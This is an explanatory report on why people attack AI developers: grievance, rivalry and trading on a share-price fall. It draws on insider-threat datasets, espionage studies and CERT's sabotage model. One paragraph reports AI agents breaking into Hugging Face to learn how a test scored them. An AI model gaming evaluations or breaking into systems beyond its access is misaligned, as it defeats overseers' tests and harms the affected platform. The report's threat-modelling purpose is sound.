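# Grievance, Rivalry and Market Manipulation as Motives for Attacks on AI Developers

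## What counts as a motive, and what AI developers have to lose

A motive is a person's reason for committing an act. Some people who attack companies steal data to sell it. Others want revenge on an employer, hope to stop a technology they think is dangerous, or work for a competitor. A few have bet that the company's share price will fall and want to make that happen. Intelligence services and corporate security teams have sorted such motives for decades, mostly with spies and ordinary office networks in mind. AI developers, or AI labs, are a newer target. They are the companies that train frontier AI models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance. A security team at one of them plans its defences around a threat model, a structured account of who might attack, why, with what means, and what they would damage.

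### Attackers, incidents and money

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or intern who misuses access or knowledge gained through the job. An external attacker is a person or group that never had legitimate access to the target. Sources classify former employees differently. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers anyone who "has or had" authorized access or knowledge, including vendors, repair staff and people who do harm through carelessness. *VERIS Actors*, from Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a large dataset of breaches, lists former employees as external threats, alongside criminal groups and governments. The difference matters most for grievance, which is a wrong that a person feels they have suffered, usually from an employer or colleague, and wants to redress or avenge. Dismissal is an obvious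 source of grievance, and a count of insiders that uses Verizon's definition leaves out people who attack after they are dismissed.

A serious incident is violence or attempted violence, theft of core technology, deliberate disruption of training or services, or financial trading that exploits harm or confidential information. Trading is included even though an employee who buys or sells shares using confidential information may not damage or copy anything.

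Motives can be divided first by where the money comes from, if there is any. Direct gain is money from the act itself, such as a ransom or the $40,000 a contractor gets for selling a copied customer database. Indirect profit is money the attacker makes elsewhere because of the act, for example by betting that a chatbot company's shares will fall and then knocking the chatbot offline. A nonmonetary motive, such as revenge, ideology, loyalty or status, would remain even if the act could bring no money. For example, an engineer might delete his old team's code a week after his dismissal and make no money from it.

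Two questions are enough to classify most cases. The first is whether the person would still act if there were no money to be made. If so, they have a nonmonetary motive, perhaps alongside others. If not, the second question is whether the act would still make money if the share price and every competitor's sales stayed the same. If it would, the gain is direct; otherwise it is indirect. Rivalry, the wish to gain on a competitor by taking from it or setting it back, can be monetary or nonmonetary. A company that sabotages a competitor wants the competitor's customers, which is indirect profit, whereas a state or a jealous colleague may care only about rank.

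### Betting on a fall

Profiting from a fall in a share price requires an instrument that gains value when the price drops. Two such instruments are common, and both are legal.

In a short sale, a trader sells borrowed shares, aiming to buy them back for less after the price falls. Suppose she borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $100 each, for $100,000. If the price drops to $80, she can buy 1,000 shares for $80,000, return them to the lender and keep $20,000, less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $130 instead, buying them back leaves her with a $30,000 loss, plus the fee. Her potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit.

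A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose the trader pays $3 a share, or $3,000, for the right to sell 1,000 shares at $95 during the next month. If the price drops to $80, each option is worth $15, so she collects $15,000 and makes a profit of $12,000, four times her stake. If the price stays above $95 all month, she loses only the $3,000.

A put option suits someone who has little capital but a good idea of when bad news will come. Someone who plans to cause the bad news has a good idea of its timing, which is why a threat model should include options.

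### Trigger, emotion, goal and payoff

Accounts of insider attacks often conflate four things. The trigger event is the dismissal, demotion, dispute or similar event after which a person decides to act. The emotion is what the person feels, such as anger or humiliation. The goal is what the person wants to bring about, and the payoff is what the person actually receives. For example, CISA writes that many malicious insiders want to "get even" over unmet expectations about promotions or bonuses, or over termination. That description combines a goal, a hint of an emotion and two kinds of trigger. The same passage mentions people who stole intellectual property "in the false hope of advancing their careers". Their goal was career advancement, but they received no payoff.

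Separating the trigger, the payoff and the goal is useful because the evidence for each comes from different sources. Personnel files show the trigger, and bank and brokerage records show the payoff, but investigators have to learn the goal from messages or testimony, or guess it. Employers can do the most about the trigger, since they usually create it. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material includes guidance on employees who leave on bad terms.

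In an invented case, a manager at an AI developer gives the leadership of a project to someone else in March, and the engineer who expected it is furious. In April he copies the code for an unpublished training method. In May he joins a competitor, which pays him a $300,000 signing bonus and uses the method. The personnel department, which knows he was passed over, records the motive as grievance. A prosecutor who has his bank statements records it as direct gain. The developer's lawyers, who plan to sue the competitor, call it rivalry. All three have the facts right, but a dataset that allows only one motive per incident will omit two of their answers.

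None of them has established the engineer's goal. That would require knowing whether he would still have taken the code if he had been promoted, or if there had been no bonus, and he may not know himself. The competitor wanted the method, while the engineer may have wanted only to hurt his old manager. A motive belongs to a person or an organisation, so one incident can involve several.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is hard to fit into the definition. The attackers were OpenAI's own AI agents, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how an automated test was scoring them, according to an outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That goal involves no human grievance, rivalry or profit. Such cases also fit poorly into official definitions of an insider. *Misaligned AI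 as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these definitions refer to "a person", so an AI model with privileged access falls outside the government programmes built on them.

### Two established lists

The older list of motives comes from espionage. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Burkett writes that a CIA case officer asked why people spy will answer money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. The C can also stand for coercion and the E for excitement. Burkett treats revenge as part of ego. His examples include an army officer passed over for promotion and a disgruntled diplomat, both waiting for someone to flatter them and offer a chance to retaliate.

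Burkett also thinks MICE is no longer useful. His main example is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Ames wanted $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy and planned a single exchange. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin paid him, then told him that the Soviets' one concern was his safety, and that they could not protect him without knowing who might expose him. Ames wrote out the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Money explains the visit much better than it explains the list, which Ames wrote partly out of fear and partly because Cherkashin was skilled at winning his confidence. Burkett would replace MICE with six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, but these describe how a recruiter wins someone over and are less useful for identifying what that person wanted.

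Corporate security professionals have borrowed the scheme anyway. *All About MICE*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, applies it to insiders recruited by a competitor or a state, and sensibly warns that most recruits have more than one motive. One of its examples is Matthew Lange, a disgruntled former employee of the aircraft manufacturer RAPCO who offered to sell its manufacturing secrets. ASIS lists his motives as probably money and ego, which treats his grievance as part of ego rather than as a separate motive.

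Intel built the second list for defenders. The company had left motive out of its 2007 taxonomy of attackers, reasoning that a business would defend itself the same way whether the attacker wanted fame or money. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that Intel changed its mind because motive narrows the choice of target and affects how long an attacker will persist. Casey lists ten motivations. Four concern money, advantage or standing (personal financial gain, organizational gain, dominance and notoriety), and three come from feeling or conviction (disgruntlement, ideology and personal satisfaction). Of the other three, coercion covers people who act under threat, accidental covers those who mean no harm, and unpredictable covers those whose reasons can't be identified. An attacker can have several motivations, and Casey distinguishes the defining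 one from secondary ones. He also separates an organisation's motivation from that of the individual who works for it, so a competitor may seek organizational gain through an employee who wants the pay.

| Motive | MICE | Intel, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gain | Money | Personal financial gain |
| Indirect profit from a bet on the share price | Absent | Absent |
| Rivalry between companies or states | Absent (it is the recruiter's motive) | Organizational gain; dominance |
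| Rivalry with a colleague | Ego, at a stretch | Dominance, at a stretch |
| Grievance | Ego | Disgruntlement |
| Ideology | Ideology | Ideology |
| Status or thrill | Ego or excitement | Notoriety; personal satisfaction |
| Fear of a threat | Coercion or compromise | Coercion |
| No hostile or no discernible motive | Absent | Accidental; unpredictable |

Intel's list is the better fit. It gives grievance its own entry and usefully distinguishes it from ideology, since only disgruntlement implies earlier dealings with the target. Its weakest entry is "unpredictable", which Casey uses for a small anarchist group. By his account, the group began shooting at nanotechnology companies' scientists in 2012, injuring several, because it believed they were working on implants for monitoring thoughts. That motive looks like ideology. The label reflects the surprise of the security managers, who had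 probably prepared for threats to the chief executive without considering the laboratory staff.

Neither list covers someone who bets on a fall in a share price. In MICE, "money" means whatever a recruiter pays, and someone who buys put options and then sabotages a data centre needs no recruiter. Intel's "organizational gain" does cover sabotage of a competitor, which is one route to indirect profit. But someone who holds puts makes money from the harm itself, while Intel's "personal financial gain" describes people who are mostly indifferent to the damage they cause and who, apart from stealing, do not usually go out of their way to harm the target.

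An attacker who holds put options can profit from an outage, a leak or a frightening rumour, provided that investors react. Casey predicts that profit-seeking criminals will take only what they can easily turn into cash, which is reasonable for thieves but does not hold for attackers like this. A team that protects only what a thief could sell would overlook these threats.

### Assets and the motives that point at them

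*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. That makes them attractive to attackers motivated by direct gain or rivalry. Someone who believes that powerful models should belong to everybody might also steal and publish them.

*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares these insights with model weights. A thief can run stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but that actor can apply it to one generation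 of models after another. Since a lone thief can seldom use an insight himself, stealing one suggests rivalry as the motive, or direct gain if he has a buyer. Some of the most valuable insights can be explained in a short conversation, and employees who change jobs take them along whether or not they mean to. The RAND study grades defences by the attacker's capability and does not consider motive.

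*Training runs* tie up expensive chips for weeks or months, and someone who corrupts the data or deletes the saved progress can waste much of that computing time. Sabotaging a run gives the attacker nothing to sell, so it suggests grievance, ideology or a competitor that wants time to catch up, although an extortionist could threaten sabotage to demand a ransom.

*Staff* are a target for people with a grievance or a cause. As in the 2012 shootings, such an attacker may choose researchers who are unknown outside their field.

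Attacks on *reputation* have the same two motives and usually take the form of leaks. Reputation is also where harm to a company begins to reach its investors. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the ways an AI system's failure could affect them: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. He was thinking of accidents, but a deliberate attack could hurt investors in the same ways.

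An attacker seeking indirect profit would try to move a developer's *share price*, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 19, 2026. The company sold them at $83 and they opened that day at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), a one percent fall would erase $15 billion. Someone betting on that fall would capture only a small fraction of it, limited by the size of their position, but could still make more than most thieves get for stolen data.

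Before that morning, nobody could short Anthropic on a stock exchange. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has had listed shares since 2004, but it is so large and varied that trouble at its AI laboratory alone would probably move the share price less. Past attacks on AI developers therefore provide very little evidence about this motive, and most of the evidence has to come from other industries.

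## How often each motive appears in the datasets

In one well-known American study, revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of insider attacks. In Verizon's latest figures, a grudge motivated only 4% of breaches in which insiders deliberately misused their access. Both figures are probably about right for the cases they cover, and they differ mostly because the researchers collected different kinds of case. None of the datasets below is about AI developers. None has a separate category for indirect profit either, so someone who sabotaged a company to win a bet on its shares would be listed as financially motivated, if the case was included at all.

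### Breaches of every kind

The largest dataset, used for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, contains 31,861 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, of which 22,625 were breaches. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised person. Almost a hundred organisations supply cases, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, and Verizon's analysts convert them into one vocabulary. The analysts do not claim that the dataset represents all breaches.

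Financial gain is by far the most common motive. *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, puts it at 88% of breaches and espionage at 13%. The figures total more than 100% because a breach can have several motives. Even if every espionage case also had a financial motive, only 12% of breaches would be left for revenge, ideology and everything else, and the true remainder is probably much smaller.

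Ideology accounts for 1% of breaches in agriculture, entertainment, mining and transport, 2% in education and among information companies, and 3% in simple attacks on web applications. The mix of motives varies a lot by industry. Among utilities, 71% of breaches involve espionage and 36% involve money, while in professional services 96% involve money. An AI developer would probably count as an information or professional services company, although its assets may be more like those that attract spies to utilities.

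The espionage share also changes from year to year. It rose 163% to 17% in the 2025 edition of Verizon's report. According to ASIS International, Verizon attributed the rise mainly to espionage cases that had become public, so part of the change reflects which cases were visible.

Verizon's figures on insiders are the best evidence on grudges. Staff who deliberately misused their access caused 766 breaches, between 3% and 4% of the total. The most common motive was convenience, at 60%, typically an employee emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% of these breaches, espionage in 4%, a grudge in 4% and fun in 2%. Excluding the convenience cases, in which people meant no harm, money accounts for roughly four fifths and grudges for about a tenth.

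Four percent of 766 is about 31 breaches, or one in every 730 in the whole collection. This estimate is crude because it assumes that cases with unknown motives resemble the others, and it leaves out anyone with a grudge who was not on staff at the time. But the order of magnitude looks plausible. Verizon's summary table of motives for 13 industries includes ideology at shares as low as 1% but does not include grudges.

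### Fraud, theft and sabotage by insiders

Much of what people quote about vengeful insiders comes from an early-2000s project by the US Secret Service, which investigates computer fraud, and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They gathered insider cases from 1996 to 2002 in banking, telecommunications, government and other critical sectors, using news and court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations. Researchers started with the harm and worked back to when the person first had the idea. They used court records, investigators' files and interviews to answer several hundred questions about each case.

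*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), the first of the datasets to be published, covered 23 banking incidents by 26 people: 15 frauds, four thefts of intellectual property and four acts of sabotage. Money motivated 81% of the people and revenge 23%. Dissatisfaction with the company's management, culture or policies motivated 15%, as did a desire for respect. The perpetrators had more than one motive in 27% of the incidents.

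The 23% represents six people, but only four people carried out the sabotage, so at least two of the insiders who wanted revenge must have committed fraud or theft instead. One man whose employer had dismissed him told the researchers he wanted staff "to feel the shame [he] had to go home with that night". Even this clear case of revenge had a second motive, because he also wanted managers to see that they should have listened to his advice on computer security.

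*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), the second report of that name, covers 49 incidents of sabotage across all sectors. Of these, 63% were at information and telecommunications organisations, and 86% of the insiders held technical jobs. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of incidents. In 41%, the insider wanted to settle a particular grievance or issue. Respect, company policy and company culture each came up in 12%. In 57%, the insider had more than one motive.

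A specific event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of cases. The most common trigger was dismissal (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Before the attack, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, nearly always about work. These events and grievances are the elements of the model of sabotage that CERT published in 2008.

Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the saboteurs. Employers had fired 48% of them and laid off 7%, but 38% had resigned, so a company that watches only the people it dismisses would miss many of them. In 26% of cases, the attack was possible because the employer had never closed a departed worker's access.

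According to Keeney and colleagues, 85% of the insiders did not consider how severe the consequences might be. This figure is uncertain because the researchers interviewed only one of the saboteurs and had to infer what the others had considered from files and other people's accounts. If it is right, the threat of punishment may do little to deter such insiders, even though 90% of them faced criminal charges and courts convicted 83% of those charged.

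The saboteurs were also more conspicuous than the bank insiders. 80% of them had drawn attention for worrying behaviour, such as arguments, lateness or poor work, and 57% had seemed disgruntled to others. The equivalent figures in the banking study were 27% and 19%, so people who steal for money seem to stand out less.

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised companies on security, sorted its cases by what the insider did. CPNI's *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013) does not report how often each motive appears, but it cites a business survey that indicates how common sabotage is compared with other kinds of misuse. In that survey, 6% of organisations had experienced at least one case of sabotage, while 31% of large organisations and 12% of small ones had experienced misuse of confidential information.

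### Espionage

Spies are a small and unusual group, but researchers have studied their motives more closely than anyone else's. The US Defense Department's personnel security researchers keep a database of Americans who committed espionage or related offences. It listed 209 people for 1947 to 2015. The coders used published material to choose a main motive and any secondary ones for each person, and they acknowledged that the ranking was subjective.

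Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 people (49%). Loyalty to another country or cause, a category that includes ideology, was the main motive for 52 (25%). Disgruntlement, meaning resentment at how they had been treated, usually at work, was the main motive for 27 (13%). Another 19 (9%) mainly wanted to please someone. The main motive for the other nine was coercion, thrills or a desire for recognition.

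Money was the main motive for 63% of spies who began in the 1980s but only 37% of those who began in 1990 or later, when divided loyalties reached 35%. The figures for the later period depend on the edition. The Washington Times (2008) reported on an earlier edition with 37 spies since 1990, of whom 17 had acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and 10 for money. The later edition, which also includes leaks, economic espionage and breaches of export controls, has 67 people for the period, with money narrowly ahead, 25 to 24. The editions differ on money only for these newer cases, since both have 77 people who began before 1990 and acted mainly for money.

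Spies motivated by money were not always paid. Of those who began spying in 1990 or later, 68% received no payment, many because the authorities caught them first. Stings may also make financial motives look more common, because an investigator who offers cash will tend to catch people who want it. Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine specialist, delivered secrets to FBI agents after a letter from "Vladimir" in Russia promised to pay him well. He said that he needed the money and also liked the thrill.

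The table compares the shares. A case can count under more than one heading, except in the row for spies' main motives.

| Dataset | Period | Size | Cases that qualified | Money | Revenge or grievance | Ideology or loyalty | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, all breaches | Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | 22,625 breaches | Data definitely disclosed | 88% | Probably under 1% | 1–2% in six industries | Espionage 13% |
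| Verizon, insider misuse | Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | 766 breaches | Deliberate misuse of access by current staff | 33% | 4% | Not listed | Convenience 60%; espionage 4%; fun 2% |
| Randazzo and colleagues | 1996–2002 | 26 people, 23 incidents | Fraud, theft and sabotage in banking and finance | 81% | 23% | Not listed | Respect 15%; dissatisfaction with the company 15% |
| Keeney and colleagues | 1996–2002 | 49 incidents | Sabotage, or harm to a particular person | Excluded if the main motive | 84% | Not listed | Respect 12%; company policy 12%; company culture 12% |
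| American spies, main motive | 1947–2015 | 209 people | Publicly known offenders | 49% | 13% | 25% | Pleasing someone 9% |
| American spies, any motive | 1947–2015 | 209 people | Publicly known offenders | 65% | 28% | 31% | Pleasing someone 19%; recognition 13%; thrills 12% |

### Why revenge can be 84% or 4%

Keeney and colleagues included a case only if the insider's main goal was to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. They excluded cases where the main motive was financial gain or the theft of information or property. The 84% is therefore a share of sabotage cases and does not apply to insider crime as a whole, because the rule excludes most theft and fraud. Keeney and colleagues state the rule openly and caution that their cases "may or may not be representative" of those missing from media, court and Secret Service records.

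The banking study is a useful check on the sabotage study because the same programme used the same methods and covered the same years. The banking study included fraud and theft as well as sabotage, and revenge was a motive in 23% of its cases. The two studies should not be added together, because they almost certainly share four cases. Four of the 49 incidents in the sabotage study (8%) were in banking, and the banking study also had four sabotage incidents. Both reports describe a system administrator who put the system out of action for three days after his employer disabled his account but forgot his remote access.

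Verizon's rules, by contrast, exclude some grievance cases. Vitek Boden, one of CPNI's examples, quit an Australian company that installed sewage controls for a local council. When the council refused him a job, he took revenge by tampering with the controls until 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and rivers. This is a clear case of grievance, but it would not count towards Verizon's 4%. Verizon would class Boden as an outsider because he had left his job, and it would not class the event as a breach because no data leaked. Applied to the 49 sabotage cases, the rule about former staff alone would remove about 29 from the insider count.

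The breach requirement affects more than the figures for insiders. Verizon recorded 5,514 denial-of-service incidents, in which attackers usually flood a service until it stops working, and only three were breaches. An attacker can embarrass a company or interrupt its service without copying any files, so shares based on breaches will understate how common such attackers are, whatever their motives.

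An invented example shows how much the mix of cases matters. Suppose an investigator has 100 insider cases, of which 60 are frauds, 15 are thefts of information and 25 are sabotage. Revenge plays a part in 5% of the frauds and 20% of the thefts. For sabotage, take the 84% from the real study. The overall share is then

0.60 × 5% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.25 × 84% = 27%.

Now suppose that sabotage is rarer, with five cases in 100, and that fraud makes up the difference.

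| Kind of case | Share involving revenge | First mix | Of which revenge | Second mix | Of which revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5% | 60 | 3 | 80 | 4 |
| Theft of information | 20% | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Sabotage | 84% | 25 | 21 | 5 | 4 |
| All cases | | 100 | 27 | 100 | 11 |

Revenge is the motive in 84% of sabotage cases in both mixes, but its share of all cases drops from 27% in the first mix to 11% in the second.

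Sabotage accounted for four of the 23 banking incidents, or 17%, which falls between its shares in the two mixes. The survey that CPNI cites suggests a lower share, but it counts organisations with at least one case, so a company with fifty cases of misuse counts the same as a company with one. A share between 5% and 25% seems a reasonable estimate for ordinary companies. It might be different at a company with little cash to embezzle and a lot of expensive computing to disrupt.

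The example also works in reverse. In the first mix, 21 of the 27 vengeful insiders are saboteurs. An investigator who finds wiped servers has good reason to look for someone with a grievance, and much more reason than one who finds money missing at the same company.

The sabotage study also cannot show how likely a given dismissal is to lead to an attack, because the researchers started with attackers and looked backwards. If a company dismissed 1,000 people over ten years and two of them sabotaged it, both would count toward the 92% with a trigger event, but the 998 who left quietly would not appear in the data. The 92% figure is therefore compatible with a risk of one in 20 or one in 20,000.

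### Cases and motives that go unrecorded

Many cases never reach a dataset. Organisations don't report them because the damage is too small to prosecute, they lack evidence or they fear the publicity. Colleagues also fail to report incidents. For *Economic Espionage*, researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, sent employees three increasingly blatant messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries. The researchers put the reporting rate for insider-threat incidents at no more than 39%.

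Under-reporting probably distorts the motive shares, because some kinds of case are more likely to surface than others. Sabotage tends to be noticed because a system stops or the data look wrong. Data theft is harder to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. Verizon describes insiders who take data to a new employer or a business of their own as "notoriously difficult to detect". Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, passed documents to Russia for years using access that his job legitimately gave him.

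Suppose that a group of companies suffers 100 acts of sabotage and 100 thefts, and that 90 of the acts of sabotage and 30 of the thefts are discovered. Sabotage would make up half of the incidents but three quarters of the dataset. The dataset would therefore overstate how common revenge is and understate theft for a competitor or a foreign state. Any estimate for AI developers has the same problem, because an attacker would steal model weights by copying them, which is easier to miss than sabotage.

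Other cases in the dataset have no recorded motive. Verizon excludes these when it calculates how common each motive is. Its chart of motives covers 18,175 breaches, about 4,450 fewer than the full collection. About 1,750 of the missing breaches were probably accidents, where motive is hardly relevant. That leaves about 2,700 deliberate breaches with no recorded motive.

This makes little difference to the financial category. If none of the 2,700 were financial, the financial share of deliberate breaches would fall from 88% to about 77%, still far ahead of any other motive. Small categories could change much more. If just one in 50 of those breaches came from a grudge, that would add 54 cases to the 31 or so estimated above, nearly tripling the total. That could well be the case, because some motives are easier to record than others. A ransom demand makes the financial motive obvious, while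 a grudge may come out only if somebody interviews the people involved.

### One person, several motives

In the spy database, disgruntlement's share depends on how it is counted. Disgruntlement was the only motive for 11 of the 209 people (5%), the main motive for 27 (13%), and a motive of any strength for 59 (28%). It also made up 16% of the 363 motives that the researchers assigned. All four percentages are correct, so a writer could make grievance look trivial or important by choosing among them.

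The 84% in the sabotage study includes everyone for whom revenge played any part. Since 57% of cases involved several motives, revenge may have been the main motive for a smaller share, which Keeney and colleagues do not report. The comparable figure for spies is therefore 28%, about a third as high.

Some acts cannot be assigned to a single motive. Jessica Harper, who worked in the fraud department of Lloyds Bank, stole £2.4 million over five years by submitting false invoices. CPNI records that she felt she deserved the money for working such long hours. She gained directly from the theft, but her sense of being underpaid may have allowed her to commit it.

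Motives are also harder to classify when an organisation is behind the attack. In the 2025 figures that ASIS International summarised, state-sponsored attackers had an espionage motive in 74% of incidents and a financial one in 28%. North Korea has placed programmers in foreign companies under stolen identities, and Verizon's analysts think the vast majority of this activity is meant to collect salaries. The programmers want wages and their government wants foreign currency, so neither needs a grievance against the employer. Even so, an employer with valuable code has let a hostile state's worker into its systems.

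The datasets' categories capture rivalry less well than the other motives. When an employee takes designs to a competitor, Verizon's analysts may record the motive as espionage, because the data were proprietary, or as financial gain, because the employee hoped to benefit in the new job. The table has no row for rivalry, and adding up the espionage figures would miss some cases and include others that have nothing to do with competition. Case records are a better guide to this motive.

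### Counting damage

All of these shares count each attack equally, whether it caused a $500 nuisance or ruined a company, but the losses were extremely uneven. In the sabotage study, 42% of organisations lost $20,000 or less, while 9% lost between $1 million and $5 million and 2% lost more than $10 million. The 11% that lost more than $1 million bore at least 85% of the total, even if every smaller loss was at the top of its range and every larger one at the bottom. One of the costliest attacks was by a system administrator at a defence manufacturer who resented his shrinking role. His hidden program deleted the only remaining copy of the software that ran production. The company put the damage at over $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

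CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004) reported banking losses ranging from $168 to nearly $700 million. The largest was presumably caused by the currency trader in the study, who falsified records for years to hide losses of more than $600 million. He did it to keep his job, and he collected large bonuses while doing so. The study also includes a disgruntled employee who quit over his annual bonus and left behind a program that deleted 10 billion files, causing about $3 million in damage. Each case counts as one incident, although the trader's losses were about 200 times larger.

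Counting by damage therefore makes financial gain look even more dominant in the banking sample, but almost entirely because of one man. If the auditors had caught him in his first year, the shares could look quite different. With samples of 23 and 49, a ranking of motives by damage mostly reflects the one or two worst cases, and the next very large loss could come from someone whose motive is rare in every row of the table.

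## Grievance: how a workplace wrong becomes sabotage

Most people with a complaint against their employer never damage anything. Keeney and colleagues found that revenge was a motive in 84% of their sabotage cases, but that figure does not explain why only a few aggrieved people attack. In 2008, researchers at CERT built a model from the same cases to try to explain this. Two recent cases, one at an American manufacturer and one at ByteDance, give some idea of how accurate the model is.

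### What makes a complaint a grievance

People with a grievance blame someone for wronging them, but they may not actually have been wronged. An engineer whose manager cancels his project for sound reasons may be as bitter as one whose manager cancels it out of spite.

Employees who are generally dissatisfied usually do not want redress or revenge. Someone who finds the hours too long and the managers dull may simply look for another job.

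Greed after a denied reward is hard to tell apart from grievance because both begin with the same event. Suppose two analysts each expect a $50,000 bonus and receive nothing. One steals $50,000 through false invoices, and the other deletes the department's files. If the company had paid the bonus late and without an apology, the thief would probably have been satisfied, while the saboteur might still have wanted his manager to suffer. A denied reward can also produce both motives in one person. In the UBS logic bomb case, an administrator angry about his bonus damaged the bank's network and bet that its shares would fall.

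A researcher who crashes a colleague's program to get the chips it was running on will probably stop once he has them, but one who feels wronged may crash it even when he has no use for the chips. In a Beijing case, the motive seems to have been rivalry over resources alone. According to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, an algorithm engineer deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data to free server space for his own use. The deletion crippled the company's AI research, and the engineer went to prison. On this account he had no grievance, though a fuller report of the trial might show otherwise.

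### CERT's model, step by step

The 2005 sabotage study recorded separate facts about the insiders, their methods and the damage in its 49 cases. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, studied how such cases develop over time. Only 30 of the 49 had files detailed enough for this. The researchers used system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as a set of quantities that raise or lower one another, often in loops. A rise in one quantity leads to a further rise in that quantity in a reinforcing loop, and to a fall in a balancing loop.

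The model begins with an employee's expectations of freedom at work. For example, a systems administrator keeps personal files on the company's servers and runs the network as he likes, and his managers let him. Each freedom he gets leads him to expect more, which is the first reinforcing loop. Predispositions, such as a habit of ignoring rules, affect how fast his expectations grow.

The next step is a trigger, which Moore and colleagues call the precipitating event. It is usually something that takes away freedom or recognition the insider has grown used to. In one of their examples, a new supervisor starts enforcing rules on computer use that nobody had enforced before. The rules may be reasonable, but the administrator now gets much less freedom than he expects, and this makes him disgruntled.

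The insider's anger starts to show, and he quarrels with colleagues, arrives late or does worse work. If managers notice, they may punish him, for example with a formal reprimand, a demotion or a cut in his system privileges. They intend the punishment to reduce the misconduct, which would be a balancing loop. But it can also make him angrier and lead to more misconduct, which is a reinforcing loop. Moore and colleagues think that his predispositions largely determine which loop is stronger.

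Their diagrams show the direction of each influence but not its strength, so a small invented calculation may help. Let *m* be the number of incidents of misconduct this month and *d* the share of them that managers discover and punish. Each punishment deters *b* incidents next month and provokes *r* new ones. Next month's total is then

*m* × (1 + *d*(*r* − *b*)).

Better monitoring increases misconduct when it leads to punishments that provoke more incidents than they deter. Suppose a company has four incidents a month and punishes half of them, and each punishment deters 0.6 incidents. If each punishment also provokes 0.2 incidents, misconduct shrinks by a fifth each month and falls to about one incident a month after six months. If each provokes 1.0, misconduct grows by a fifth each month and reaches about 12. If managers in this second case discovered and punished every incident from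 the start, the monthly count would reach about 30.

Meanwhile the insider may begin to prepare. Moore and colleagues call any route to a critical system an access path, and they pay particular attention to paths unknown to the organisation. Some insiders create these themselves, for example by setting up a secret account. Managers create others when they lose track of access they have granted. A manager might give a developer the administrator's password during a busy week, keep no record of it and then resign. Hidden paths make preparations harder to discover, and a cautious insider who sees that nobody has noticed may become bolder. This effect matters less for people who act on impulse or do not care about being caught, since they may use the access they already have.

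The last step is the attack, and in many of the cases a demotion or dismissal came just before it.

In another loop, the "trust trap", managers who trust their staff monitor them less, find fewer signs of trouble, conclude that the risk is low, and trust their staff even more. Moore and colleagues accept that trust is good for morale and productivity, but they worry that managers can see little danger simply because they monitor too little to detect it.

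### The seven observations and their limits

The model rests on seven observations about the cases.

| Observation | Share of modelled cases |
|---|---|
| The insider had personal predispositions that added to the risk | 100% |
| The insider had unmet expectations | 100% |
| Stressful events, including sanctions, came before the attack | 97% |
| Supervisors or colleagues noticed worrying behaviour before the attack | 97% |
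| The organisation failed to detect technical preparations | 87% |
| The insider created access paths unknown to the organisation | 75% |
| The insider exploited weak physical or electronic access controls | 93% |

There are several reasons to doubt these very high figures. The 75% cannot be a share of all 30 cases, since 22 cases would be 73% and 23 would be 77%. Some files probably lacked the relevant information.

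Choosing cases with full files may also have raised the percentages. About 39 of all 49 saboteurs (80%) had drawn attention for worrying behaviour, compared with 29 of the 30 modelled cases (97%). If the two projects coded behaviour in the same way, only about ten of the 19 omitted saboteurs had shown such signs. Investigators may have written less about people who had behaved normally, or thin files may leave out behaviour that colleagues noticed. In either case, the model is a poorer description of saboteurs who drew little attention.

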